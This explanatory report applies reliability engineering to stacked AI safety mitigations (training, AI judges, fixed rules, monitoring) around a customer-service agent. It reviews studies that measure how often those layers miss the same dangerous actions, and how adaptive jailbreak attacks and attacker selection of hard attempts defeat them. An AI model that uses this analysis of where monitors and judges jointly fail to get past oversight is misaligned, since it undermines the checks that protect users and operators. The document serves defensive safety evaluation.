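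If the controller fails on one attempt in 1,000, the chance of a breach rises from 0.0037 to about 0.0047. The retailer might respond by adding two more judges, each of which fails on one attempt in ten. Without the controller's failures, the six mitigations would breach a two-of-six criterion on only 0.000055 of attempts. With them, the figure is still 0.00105. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.001, because the controller's failures alone cause one breach in 1,000 attempts, which is the retailer's limit.

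The training does not use the controller, so it can still prevent a leak when the controller fails. Under a one-of-four criterion, the failure rate would therefore only double, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. If every mitigation depended on the controller, the failure rate would rise to 0.0011.

Industrial protection systems have the same structure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry safety group, considers a system that shuts valves when pressure gets too high. Two of three pressure sensors must agree, a logic unit processes the signal, and one of two valves must close. The sensors contribute 0.00024 to the probability of failure, the logic unit 0.000002 and the valves 0.00105, which adds up to 0.00129. These figures include an allowance for failures with shared causes. Improving the sensors cannot bring the total below the valves' 0.00105.

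For this reason, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants (IEC, 2003) has a strict rule for shared parts. If one system performs several safety functions, the hardware and software they share must meet the requirements of the most demanding function, unless the operator can show that the less demanding functions cannot interfere with it.

### From one demand to the deployment window

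A failure rate per attempt does not tell the retailer how likely a leak is over 90 days. That depends on the number of attempts. If the stack fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a stack lets through one attempt in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the chance of a mass leak over 1,000 attempts in the deployment window is 9.5%. Adams gives a similar example, in which a vehicle with a one-in-400 chance of failing on each mission has only a 78% chance of completing 100 missions without a failure.

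The retailer claims that at least two mitigations hold on every attempt, but sets a limit of one breach in 1,000. By the same formula, a stack that just meets this limit has a 63% chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts. For a 95% chance of no breaches over the same number of attempts, the breach rate would have to be about one in 20,000. The retailer should either state the claim as a rate or adopt a much stricter limit.

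Attackers partly control the number of attempts. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC guidance, gives the basic relationship for systems that face few demands, in which the rate of harmful events equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. A thousand attempts in 90 days is about 4,000 a year, so a failure rate of 0.0001 means 0.4 mass leaks a year. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the retailer can expect four leaks a year, even though none of its mitigations has worsened.

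The window formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, so real failures are likely to cluster.

### Hidden faults and test intervals

A mitigation can also fail because it was already broken when the attempt arrived. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of an undetected fault grows over time until somebody finds and repairs it. A proof test is a periodic check for such faults.

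Suppose that the retailer's monitoring silently breaks λ times a year on average, and staff test it every T years. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The monitoring is therefore out of action for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

λ × T / 2

If a mitigation breaks once a year and staff test it monthly, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 1/24, or 4%. With weekly tests, the chance is about 1%. If staff are alerted to the fault immediately and repair it within the retailer's restoration time of 24 hours, the chance is less than 0.3%. The approximation works only when faults are rare compared with tests.

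The monitoring can fail because it is broken or because it misses an attempt while working. If it misses 10% of attempts when working and is broken 4% of the time, it fails on about 14% of attempts overall. Including these outages raises the chance of breaching the two-of-four criterion from 0.0037 to 0.0047. If the monitoring is tested monthly, a typical fault lasts two weeks, during which about 170 attempts arrive.

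HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* advises that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one, so that a test finds the fault before a real demand occurs. At 11 attempts a day with hourly tests, the product is almost a half. To follow the rule, the retailer would need automatic checks every few minutes.

Tests must also cover the whole mitigation. HSE gives the example of a valve that operators can test fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects some kinds of fault, reduces this to 0.015. Even if operators ran the partial test every hour, the probability would only fall to 0.014, because of the faults the test cannot detect. The retailer would face the same limit if it sent a test alert every few minutes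 but never tried the shutdown command.

Test schedules can make outages overlap even when the faults are independent. Suppose two monitors each break at rate λ, and staff test both on the same day, with time T between tests. Multiplying the monitors' average chances of being broken gives λ²T²/4, but The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023) shows that the correct figure is λ²T²/3, a third higher, because both monitors are most likely to be broken just before the test. For four mitigations tested together, the chance that all four are broken at once is 3.2 times the product of their average chances. The retailer can reduce this overlap at no extra cost by testing its mitigations on different days.

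### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in many industries express these results as safety integrity levels, or SILs. They come from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Level 4 is the most demanding. As Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains, the standard has different measures for systems that face at most one demand a year and for systems that face more:

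| Level | At most one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | More demands, or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one, so a single mitigation that fails on 0.1 of demands falls just outside level 1. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* found very little guidance on managing systems this weak, even though plants use them. On the low-demand scale, the retailer's stack reaches level 1 if three of its four mitigations must hold, level 2 if two must, and level 3, at the band's lower limit, if only one must.

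But the retailer cannot use the low-demand scale, because its agent faces an attempt roughly every two hours. At that rate, a probability of 0.0001 per attempt becomes about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ mass leaks per hour, nearly five times the limit for level 1. To reach level 1, the lowest on the scale, the stack could let through no more than about one attempt in 46,000. Quoting "level 3" from the low-demand scale in a safety case would therefore be badly misleading.

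Getting the number into the right band is also not enough. IEC distinguishes random hardware faults from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or another relevant factor. It acknowledges that many systematic causes can only be assessed qualitatively. If the AI judge misses a certain phrasing every time, that is a systematic failure, and the formula for random hardware faults, such as worn-out valves, is little help in estimating how often it will happen.

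The IEC standard allows engineers to combine weaker systems, for example one at level 2 and one at level 1 where they need level 3. This formally applies the multiplication argument, but the standard also requires engineers to assess whether the protective layers could fail together.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a quicker way to decide how much protection a plant needs. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs, multiplies that by the failure probability of each protective layer, and compares the result with the frequency of harm the company will tolerate. For the retailer, 4,000 attempts a year multiplied by 0.1 for each of the four layers gives 0.4 mass leaks a year. If the retailer tolerates one mass leak in 100 years, that rate is 40 times too high.

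A fifth mitigation could close the gap if it failed on no more than one in 40 of the attempts that reached it. The other four would let through fewer than one attempt a year, so the low-demand scale would apply to the fifth, and one in 40 is within level 1. The requirement for a mitigation at the end of the sequence can therefore be much easier to meet than the requirement for the whole stack.

LOPA credits a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer can prevent the harm by itself, which is why the retailer had to replace its text classifier. An independent layer works regardless of what started the event or whether the other layers have failed. An auditable layer leaves evidence a reviewer can check, such as records of drills in which staff shut the agent down within 30 minutes.

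The agent's training may not meet the second condition. A chemical plant's ordinary control system runs the process, and a fault in it can itself start an accident. IEC therefore limits the credit for such a system to a risk reduction of less than ten, unless engineers have built it to the safety standard. The retailer's model is similar because it runs the customer-service desk and can also cause the leak. If an attacker's message starts the event, the training might get credit for a risk reduction of slightly less than ten. If the agent itself starts the out-of-scope action, the training has already failed and gets no credit, which leaves three layers.

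LOPA has no simple way to represent a two-of-four criterion, since multiplying all the failure probabilities gives only the probability that every layer fails. The analyst still needs a fault tree for the retailer's full claim. The conference paper *A Streamlined Approach for Full Compliance* (2017) notes that LOPA depends heavily on complete independence between safeguards, and that complicated systems without that independence require a fault tree or a full quantitative risk analysis.

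## What does independence mean, and what does its absence cost?

The arithmetic so far assumed that the mitigations fail independently. If A is the event that one mitigation fails on a demand and B the event that another fails on the same demand, independence means that

P(B given A) = P(B)

The chance that both mitigations fail equals P(A) × P(B) only if their failures are independent. The retailer's breach rate of one attempt in 270 and its mass-leak rate of one in 10,000 both depend on this equation.

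A program that fails on a given demand will fail on it every time. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows which demand will arrive next. A program's probability of failure is the probability that the next demand belongs to the set on which it fails. Two programs fail together when a demand belongs to both their sets. They are independent only if the probability of such a demand equals the product of their individual failure probabilities, and there is no general reason why it should.

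### Separate teams and different mechanisms

People often use "independent" to describe how they built something. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that early work on fault-tolerant software had "independent" teams writing "independent" programs in the hope that the programs would fail "independently". Only the last of these three uses has a formal definition.

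Engineers have several ways to make components more independent, and so less likely to fail together, but none of them proves that the components are independent. They can separate the components, for example by using different power supplies or keeping the development teams apart. They can also force the teams to use different methods. If they know which demands one component handles badly, they can choose a second component that handles those demands well, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

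Suppose the retailer buys its AI judge from a different company than the one that supplies the agent's model. The two companies may still have trained their models on much the same public text, so both models may be weak in languages that are rare in that text. The fixed rules work differently from either model, but if one employee wrote both the rules and the judge's instructions from the same list of forbidden actions, both will miss an action that is not on the list. Different suppliers and mechanisms can make independence more likely, but the retailer has to check for it by measuring how often the mitigations fail on the same attempt.

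Ideally, two mitigations would never fail on the same demand, which is better than independence because each one would catch everything the other misses.

### The exact joint failure probability

For two mitigations with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on a demand is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to the safeguards around language models. It is exact, as long as both mitigations face the same input.

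If the agent's training and the AI judge each fail on 10% of attempts and ρ is 0.3, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. The two safeguards then fail together on 3.7% of attempts, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

The judge is still worth having. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second mitigation reduces the failure rate whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through, and correlation only shrinks that gain. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the training, and the judge stops 63 of those. It would have stopped 90 if the two mitigations were independent, so a safety case that claims 90 overstates the judge's benefit.

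A correlation can also look small when the dependence is total. If the two failure rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, which for p₁ no greater than p₂ is

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Suppose the rules and sandbox fail on 2% of attempts and the monitoring fails on 20%. The correlation between their failures can then be at most about 0.29. At that maximum, the monitoring misses every attempt that gets past the rules and sandbox, so it adds no protection. A reviewer therefore needs to know both failure rates before judging whether a correlation of 0.29 in a safety case is modest.

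Correlations between pairs also leave open how often three or four mitigations fail together, and the retailer's two-of-four criterion depends on exactly that.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers usually handle larger groups with a simpler model based on the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its redundant partners. When one cause, such as a flood, makes two or more mitigations fail, the result is called a common-cause failure.

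Suppose that beta is 0.1 for the retailer's four mitigations. Each fails on 0.1 of attempts, so shared causes account for a tenth of that, or 0.01, and causes of its own for the other 0.09. The analyst treats the shared causes as one event that disables all four mitigations at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If two of four must hold, a breach happens when the shared event occurs, or when it does not occur and at least three mitigations fail on their own:

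0.01 + 0.99 × (4 × 0.09³ × 0.91 + 0.09⁴) ≈ 0.0127

The same calculation for every version of the criterion gives:

| Mitigations that must hold | Chance of a breach if independent | Chance of a breach with beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0127 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0523 | 0.0525 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.3439 | 0.3211 |

Shared causes of failure multiply the failure rate by about 100 if one mitigation is enough and by about three and a half if two must hold. They make almost no difference if three must hold. If all four must hold, they lower the failure rate slightly, because when failures occur on the same attempts, fewer attempts have any failure.

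A shared event undermines redundancy most when there are many mitigations, because each added mitigation reduces only the chance that they all fail from their own causes. As the number of mitigations rises from one to four, that chance falls from 0.09 to 0.0081, 0.0007 and then 0.00007, while the chance of the shared event stays at 0.01. With four mitigations, the shared event causes more than 99% of the mass leaks, and a fifth mitigation with the same weakness would prevent almost none of them. The shared event limits the stack as the controller did earlier, but it is missing from the fault tree.

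If the mitigations were independent, the retailer would have a 9.5% chance of at least one mass leak over 1,000 attempts. With beta at 0.1, it should expect about ten mass leaks. To stay within its limit of one breach in 1,000 attempts, the retailer would need each mitigation to fail on no more than about 1% of attempts, compared with 6.4% under independence.

Even a weak dependence can do this. For two mitigations that each fail on 10% of demands, a beta of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09.

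The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause disables either every component or none. In practice, an unusual phrasing might defeat the training and the judge but not the rules. Richer models allow for partial failures like this. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for the chance that a cause that disables two components also disables a third, and so on. In the alpha-factor model, analysts estimate the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group.

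All these models need data. Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures in similar equipment, or they score a design on a checklist of factors such as physical separation, maintenance and differences in design. AI judges have no comparable history, so the 0.1 used here only illustrates the calculation.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

The best-known test of whether separately built components fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and Swedish railways had done the same for signals around Gothenburg. Some engineers hoped that voting would let them use less reliable programs and do less testing.

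In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

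The programs were individually very good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

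Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same cases. One Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program failed on. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in 1,000 overall, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these values. This fault made one program fail on 37 cases, and another program with the same fault failed on all 37. Another shared mistake caused fewer shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.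 This fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight cases. In all, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students who followed no prescribed method, that the problem was small and that the programs were tested too little. They also had a competing result from a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

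In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, and voting fails either way. The specification for the six UCLA programs ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ. They also cite a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which the programs did not fail independently either.

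The reply is convincing on the central point, because only a test of joint failures can show independence, and the critics had not published one. Some of the objections still limit what we can conclude from the experiment, since the programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also say their result may not extend to other applications.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the reply, groups of three programs with majority voting failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. An analyst who assumed independence and multiplied the individual failure rates would have predicted an improvement of more than 600 times, overstating the gain more than thirtyfold.

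Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Independence has become a practical question again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification.

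### Why separately built components fail on the same demands

Students who never spoke to each other still wrote programs that failed on the same demands. The NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They start from the idea that some demands are harder than others. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and measure a demand's difficulty by the share that would fail on it.

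If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any particular demand, each with a probability equal to that demand's difficulty. The dependence appears when the next demand is uncertain. Averaged over all demands, the chance that both programs fail is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, separately built programs fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict, even if the teams had no contact.

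Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 for independent coins. The difference comes from the condition the coins share, since neither coin affects the other.

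The same thing can happen to the retailer. Suppose that 80% of attempts are easy to stop, and that the other 20% are hard because they closely resemble ordinary customer-service work. Each mitigation fails on 5% of easy attempts and 30% of hard ones, which again averages 10%. On any single attempt, the four mitigations fail independently. Out of 10,000 attempts, the numbers that get past each mitigation in turn are:

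| Attempts remaining | Easy | Hard | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After the training | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the AI judge | 20 | 180 | 200 | 100 |
| After the rules and sandbox | 1 | 54 | 55 | 10 |
| After the monitoring | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Hard attempts make up a fifth of all attempts but three-fifths of those that get past the training. So the judge, which would miss 10% of all attempts, misses 20% of those that reach it. The rules then miss 27.5% of the attempts that reach them, and the monitoring misses almost 30% of those that remain. The miss rate rises because each mitigation catches a larger share of the easy attempts than of the hard ones, which leaves a higher proportion of hard attempts for the next.

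For two mitigations, this doubles the joint failure rate. For all four, it leads to 16 mass leaks instead of the one expected under independence. If at least two mitigations must hold, there are 171 breaches instead of 37.

Even small differences in difficulty matter when the target is strict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. An engineer who assumed independence would use five programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would actually need 17. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding voters makes the vote more likely to fail on those inputs, because most programs get them wrong.

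These results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can do better, and might even never fail together, but a developer can't assume it has such a pair without testing the two programs together.

### Different methods can have different hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool, so a demand that was hard for one was hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed with different methods, where each method has its own hard demands. The chance that both programs fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures whether the demands that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other.

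The covariance can be negative, in which case two mitigations fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose the retailer rewrites its fixed rules to check only how many records leave the database and where they go, regardless of how ordinary the request sounds. The rules now stop every hard attempt but miss 12.5% of the easy ones, so they still fail on 10% overall. The training lets through 400 easy attempts, and the rules miss 50 of them. The two therefore fail together on 50 attempts in 10,000, which is half as many as independence predicts and a quarter as many as the training and the judge fail on together.

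The effect also occurs in practice, though the example is a convenient one. Littlewood and Strigini report an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults did better than independence would predict. They conclude that the two mitigations with the lowest failure rates are not necessarily the best pair, since a weaker one that fails in different cases may add more.

Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit on joint failures that doesn't assume independence. On each type of attack, two mitigations cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. The training and the rewritten rules therefore fail together on at most 5% of easy attempts and none of the hard ones, or 4% overall. This limit is well above the 0.5% in the example. To use it, the retailer has to measure failure rates separately for each type of attack, because a single average would hide the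 differences between types.

Choosing the best combination of methods is harder when more than one component must hold. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute different methods across certain systems that need only one working component. For systems that need two out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice. The retailer's two-of-four criterion is therefore unlikely to have a simple rule for choosing diverse methods.

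### The attacker as a common cause

So far, a fifth of the attempts the retailer faces have been hard. That share is part of the system's operational profile, which is the mix of demands it meets in use and how often each occurs. Unlike a nuclear plant's profile, which depends on pipes and weather, the retailer's depends partly on attackers, who can look for the hard attempts and send only those.

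If they do, each of the original four mitigations fails on 30% of attempts. All four fail together on 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 of attempts, or 81 in 10,000, compared with 16 under the earlier mix and one in the first calculation. Every attempt is now equally hard, so the failures are statistically independent again, but the retailer is worse off. Low correlation in a test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the test resembles what attackers will do.

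Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether redundancy helps against an attacker depends on the attack, contrary to the common objection that anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat a second copy of it. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and can provide the service as long as at least one of them works. A fire or flood at one site has almost no effect on the other twelve. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden defect, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with little extra work. An attacker might also corrupt a single server in a way that spreads errors to the others, in which case adding servers gives the attacker more targets.

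The same servers can thus fail nearly independently under one threat and together under another, so a safety case that claims independence has to state which threats the claim covers. For the retailer, a faulty update to the judge's software may not affect the rules, but an attacker who learns how the company words its internal requests could use that knowledge against the training, the judge and the staff who read the alerts.

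Some security specialists reject any use of probability because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that even if attackers know what they intend, the next successful attack is still uncertain to defenders, who do not know who will attack, when, or with which method. They concede that estimates may be very rough, especially for a one-off attack by a hostile government, for which past data offer little guidance.

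Deliberate attacks change which event the retailer should predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the time to the first successful intrusion as one measure of security, because attackers may exploit a known weakness intensively until someone fixes it.

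## Do AI mitigations fail independently when measured?

Until 2026 almost nobody had measured how often AI mitigations fail together, although stacking them was standard advice. Alotaibi and Ahmed published measurements of seven safeguards around a language model in August 2026, and in October Yang published a study of mitigations that check an agent's actions. Three other studies from 2026 tested whether AI models make the same mistakes on mathematics, science and programming problems.

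### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang tested mitigations on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, each labeled allow, warn or block. The 560 "block" actions, such as deleting a production database, were used to check whether a mitigation misses something dangerous. Every action went to a layer of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the action's text, and to four AI judges, chat models that read the action and return a verdict. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the mitigations, so the results are weak evidence of how the mitigations would perform against a determined attacker.

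Two pairs show the main result:

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The judge in the first pair missed about 9% of the actions that got past the rules, close to its usual rate. In the second pair, each judge missed 59 actions, 29 of which the other judge also missed. Each judge therefore missed about half of the dangerous actions that the other let through, compared with a tenth of dangerous actions overall.

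All six pairs of judges failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge did. Three of the judges were Claude models and the fourth came from another company. Yang later added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge, and it was coupled with the others about as strongly as the Claude models were with each other. The retailer therefore has no reason, from these results, to expect independence if it buys its AI judge from a different company than the one that supplies its agent.

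A mitigation's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% by the stricter of his two counting methods. But any three of the judges together already stopped every action that the new rules caught, so the extension did not lower the miss rate of a stack with three judges.

Independence also helps little if a mitigation misses many dangerous actions. The original rules missed 52.9% of the 87 dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and software deployment. They missed about 6% in the other two collections, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of these and added rules after seeing failures in the other. A layer that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

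### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the joint failure rate that he observed. He calls the answer the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. If the layers fail independently, n equals the actual number of layers.

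For the two judges in the table, P is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3. The second judge therefore added about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers. This is slightly more than two because they missed the same action slightly less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The measure also applies to the earlier examples, in which each of the retailer's four mitigations failed on 10% of attempts. When a fifth of the attempts were hard, all four failed together on 16 in 10,000 attempts, which makes them equivalent to 2.8 independent layers. With a beta factor of 0.1, they were equivalent to two.

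A reading of 1 does not always mean complete coupling. Two mitigations cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone, which sets a floor for n:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

In the earlier example, where rules and a sandbox fail on 2% of attempts and monitoring fails on 20%, the floor is 1.42. A reading of 1.42 would look like almost half an extra layer, even though the monitoring would add nothing. Reports therefore have to give the floor alongside every reading.

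On Yang's stricter count, the readings were:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the four judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together were less effective than the rules combined with a single judge. The estimate in the last row is uncertain (95% interval 2.1 to 3.8) because all five layers missed the same action only twice.

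Yang concludes that he detected no coupling between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they are independent. He decided in advance to call a rules-judge pair independent only if he could show that its odds ratio lay between a half and two. This ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught, and it equals 1 if the two are independent. No pair met the standard. Three had too few joint misses to meet it even if the ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth met it on the stricter count, but not after Yang corrected for having tested four pairs.

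The gap between rule pairs and judge pairs is also clear only when all three collections of actions are pooled. Within each collection, the rule pairs had higher readings, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. All three collections came from the project that developed the rules, so Yang repeated the test on 558 risky pieces of code from another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete coupling and independence. The near-independence in the main result may therefore depend on rules that suit the actions they check.

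### What counts as a miss?

The judges in Yang's study could also return a fourth verdict, "review", which sends the action to a person. The study had no human reviewer, so Yang scored everything twice, counting "review" as a catch in the lenient count and as a miss in the strict count.

The choice mattered because one judge used the verdict far more than the others. This judge, which the records describe as GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, while each of the other judges sent between 2 and 17. Five conclusions changed with the count:

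| Result for this judge or for stacks containing it | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions it misses alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra dangerous actions caught when it joins the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
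| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

This judge was the most accurate and the least coupled to the others on the lenient count, but it was ordinary on the strict count. Eight of the 21 extra catches were actions it had referred to a reviewer, though the setup had no reviewer.

The right count depends on what happens after the verdict. Under the retailer's strict criterion, its AI judge fails if it flags a call but lets it run. A flag may still alert the staff, but they are already part of a separate mitigation, monitoring with human shutdown. If the retailer also credited the judge with their work, it would count the same people twice.

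### Which model was tested?

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of his judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name in the call records. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection about cloud services, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules.

Yang had planned to limit his main analysis to whichever version answered most batches, because he expected switches to be rare. That would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so he used all the batches instead and reported the smaller sample as a check.

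He then repeated the test with fixed model versions, and the individual failure rates changed greatly. On the lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The older version also wrongly blocked or flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. But the pattern of coupling stayed the same. On the strict count, two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18.

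The retailer's claim expires when a new model version arrives, which is only useful if the retailer can detect the change. It would need to record which version answers each call, since this may differ from the model it requested by name.

### Three quantities for mitigations under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven mitigations against attacks that adapt to them. They ran the tests on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated them on Llama-2-7B, a model from the same year that refuses more readily. The mitigations were a guard model (a separate classifier that checks both requests and answers), two text filters, two probes that read the main model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that gives the model altered copies of each request and follows the majority of the answers. An automated attacker tried to obtain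 answers to 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs.

They argue that "do these mitigations fail together?" can refer to three different quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability:** can an attacker get the same harmful request past each mitigation, using a different message for each?
- **Shared misses:** does the same message get past both mitigations?
- **Stack failure:** how often does an attacker who targets the whole stack succeed?

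An experiment that attacks each mitigation separately measures shared vulnerability, but the multiplication argument is about shared misses, which are attacks that both mitigations let through. Suppose one message can make the retailer's agent leak its customer list past the AI judge, and a different message can get the same leak past the fixed rules. The two mitigations share a vulnerability, because each can be made to let that leak through. But if the rules stop the first message and the judge stops the second, the mitigations have no misses in common.

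Neither quantity predicts stack failure. To defeat the whole stack, an attacker needs a message that gets past every mitigation at once, and such messages may be much rarer than those that defeat one. But the mitigations run in sequence, and some change the request or the model's answer, so a later mitigation may receive different input than it did when tested alone and perform worse.

### Shared vulnerability was no higher than with no mitigation

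Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no mitigation, to measure how consistently the same requests succeeded. Results from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Since no mitigation was in place, this correlation reflects only the requests, the attack and the grading. Results from two mitigations would have to correlate more strongly than this before anyone could attribute the agreement to the mitigations.

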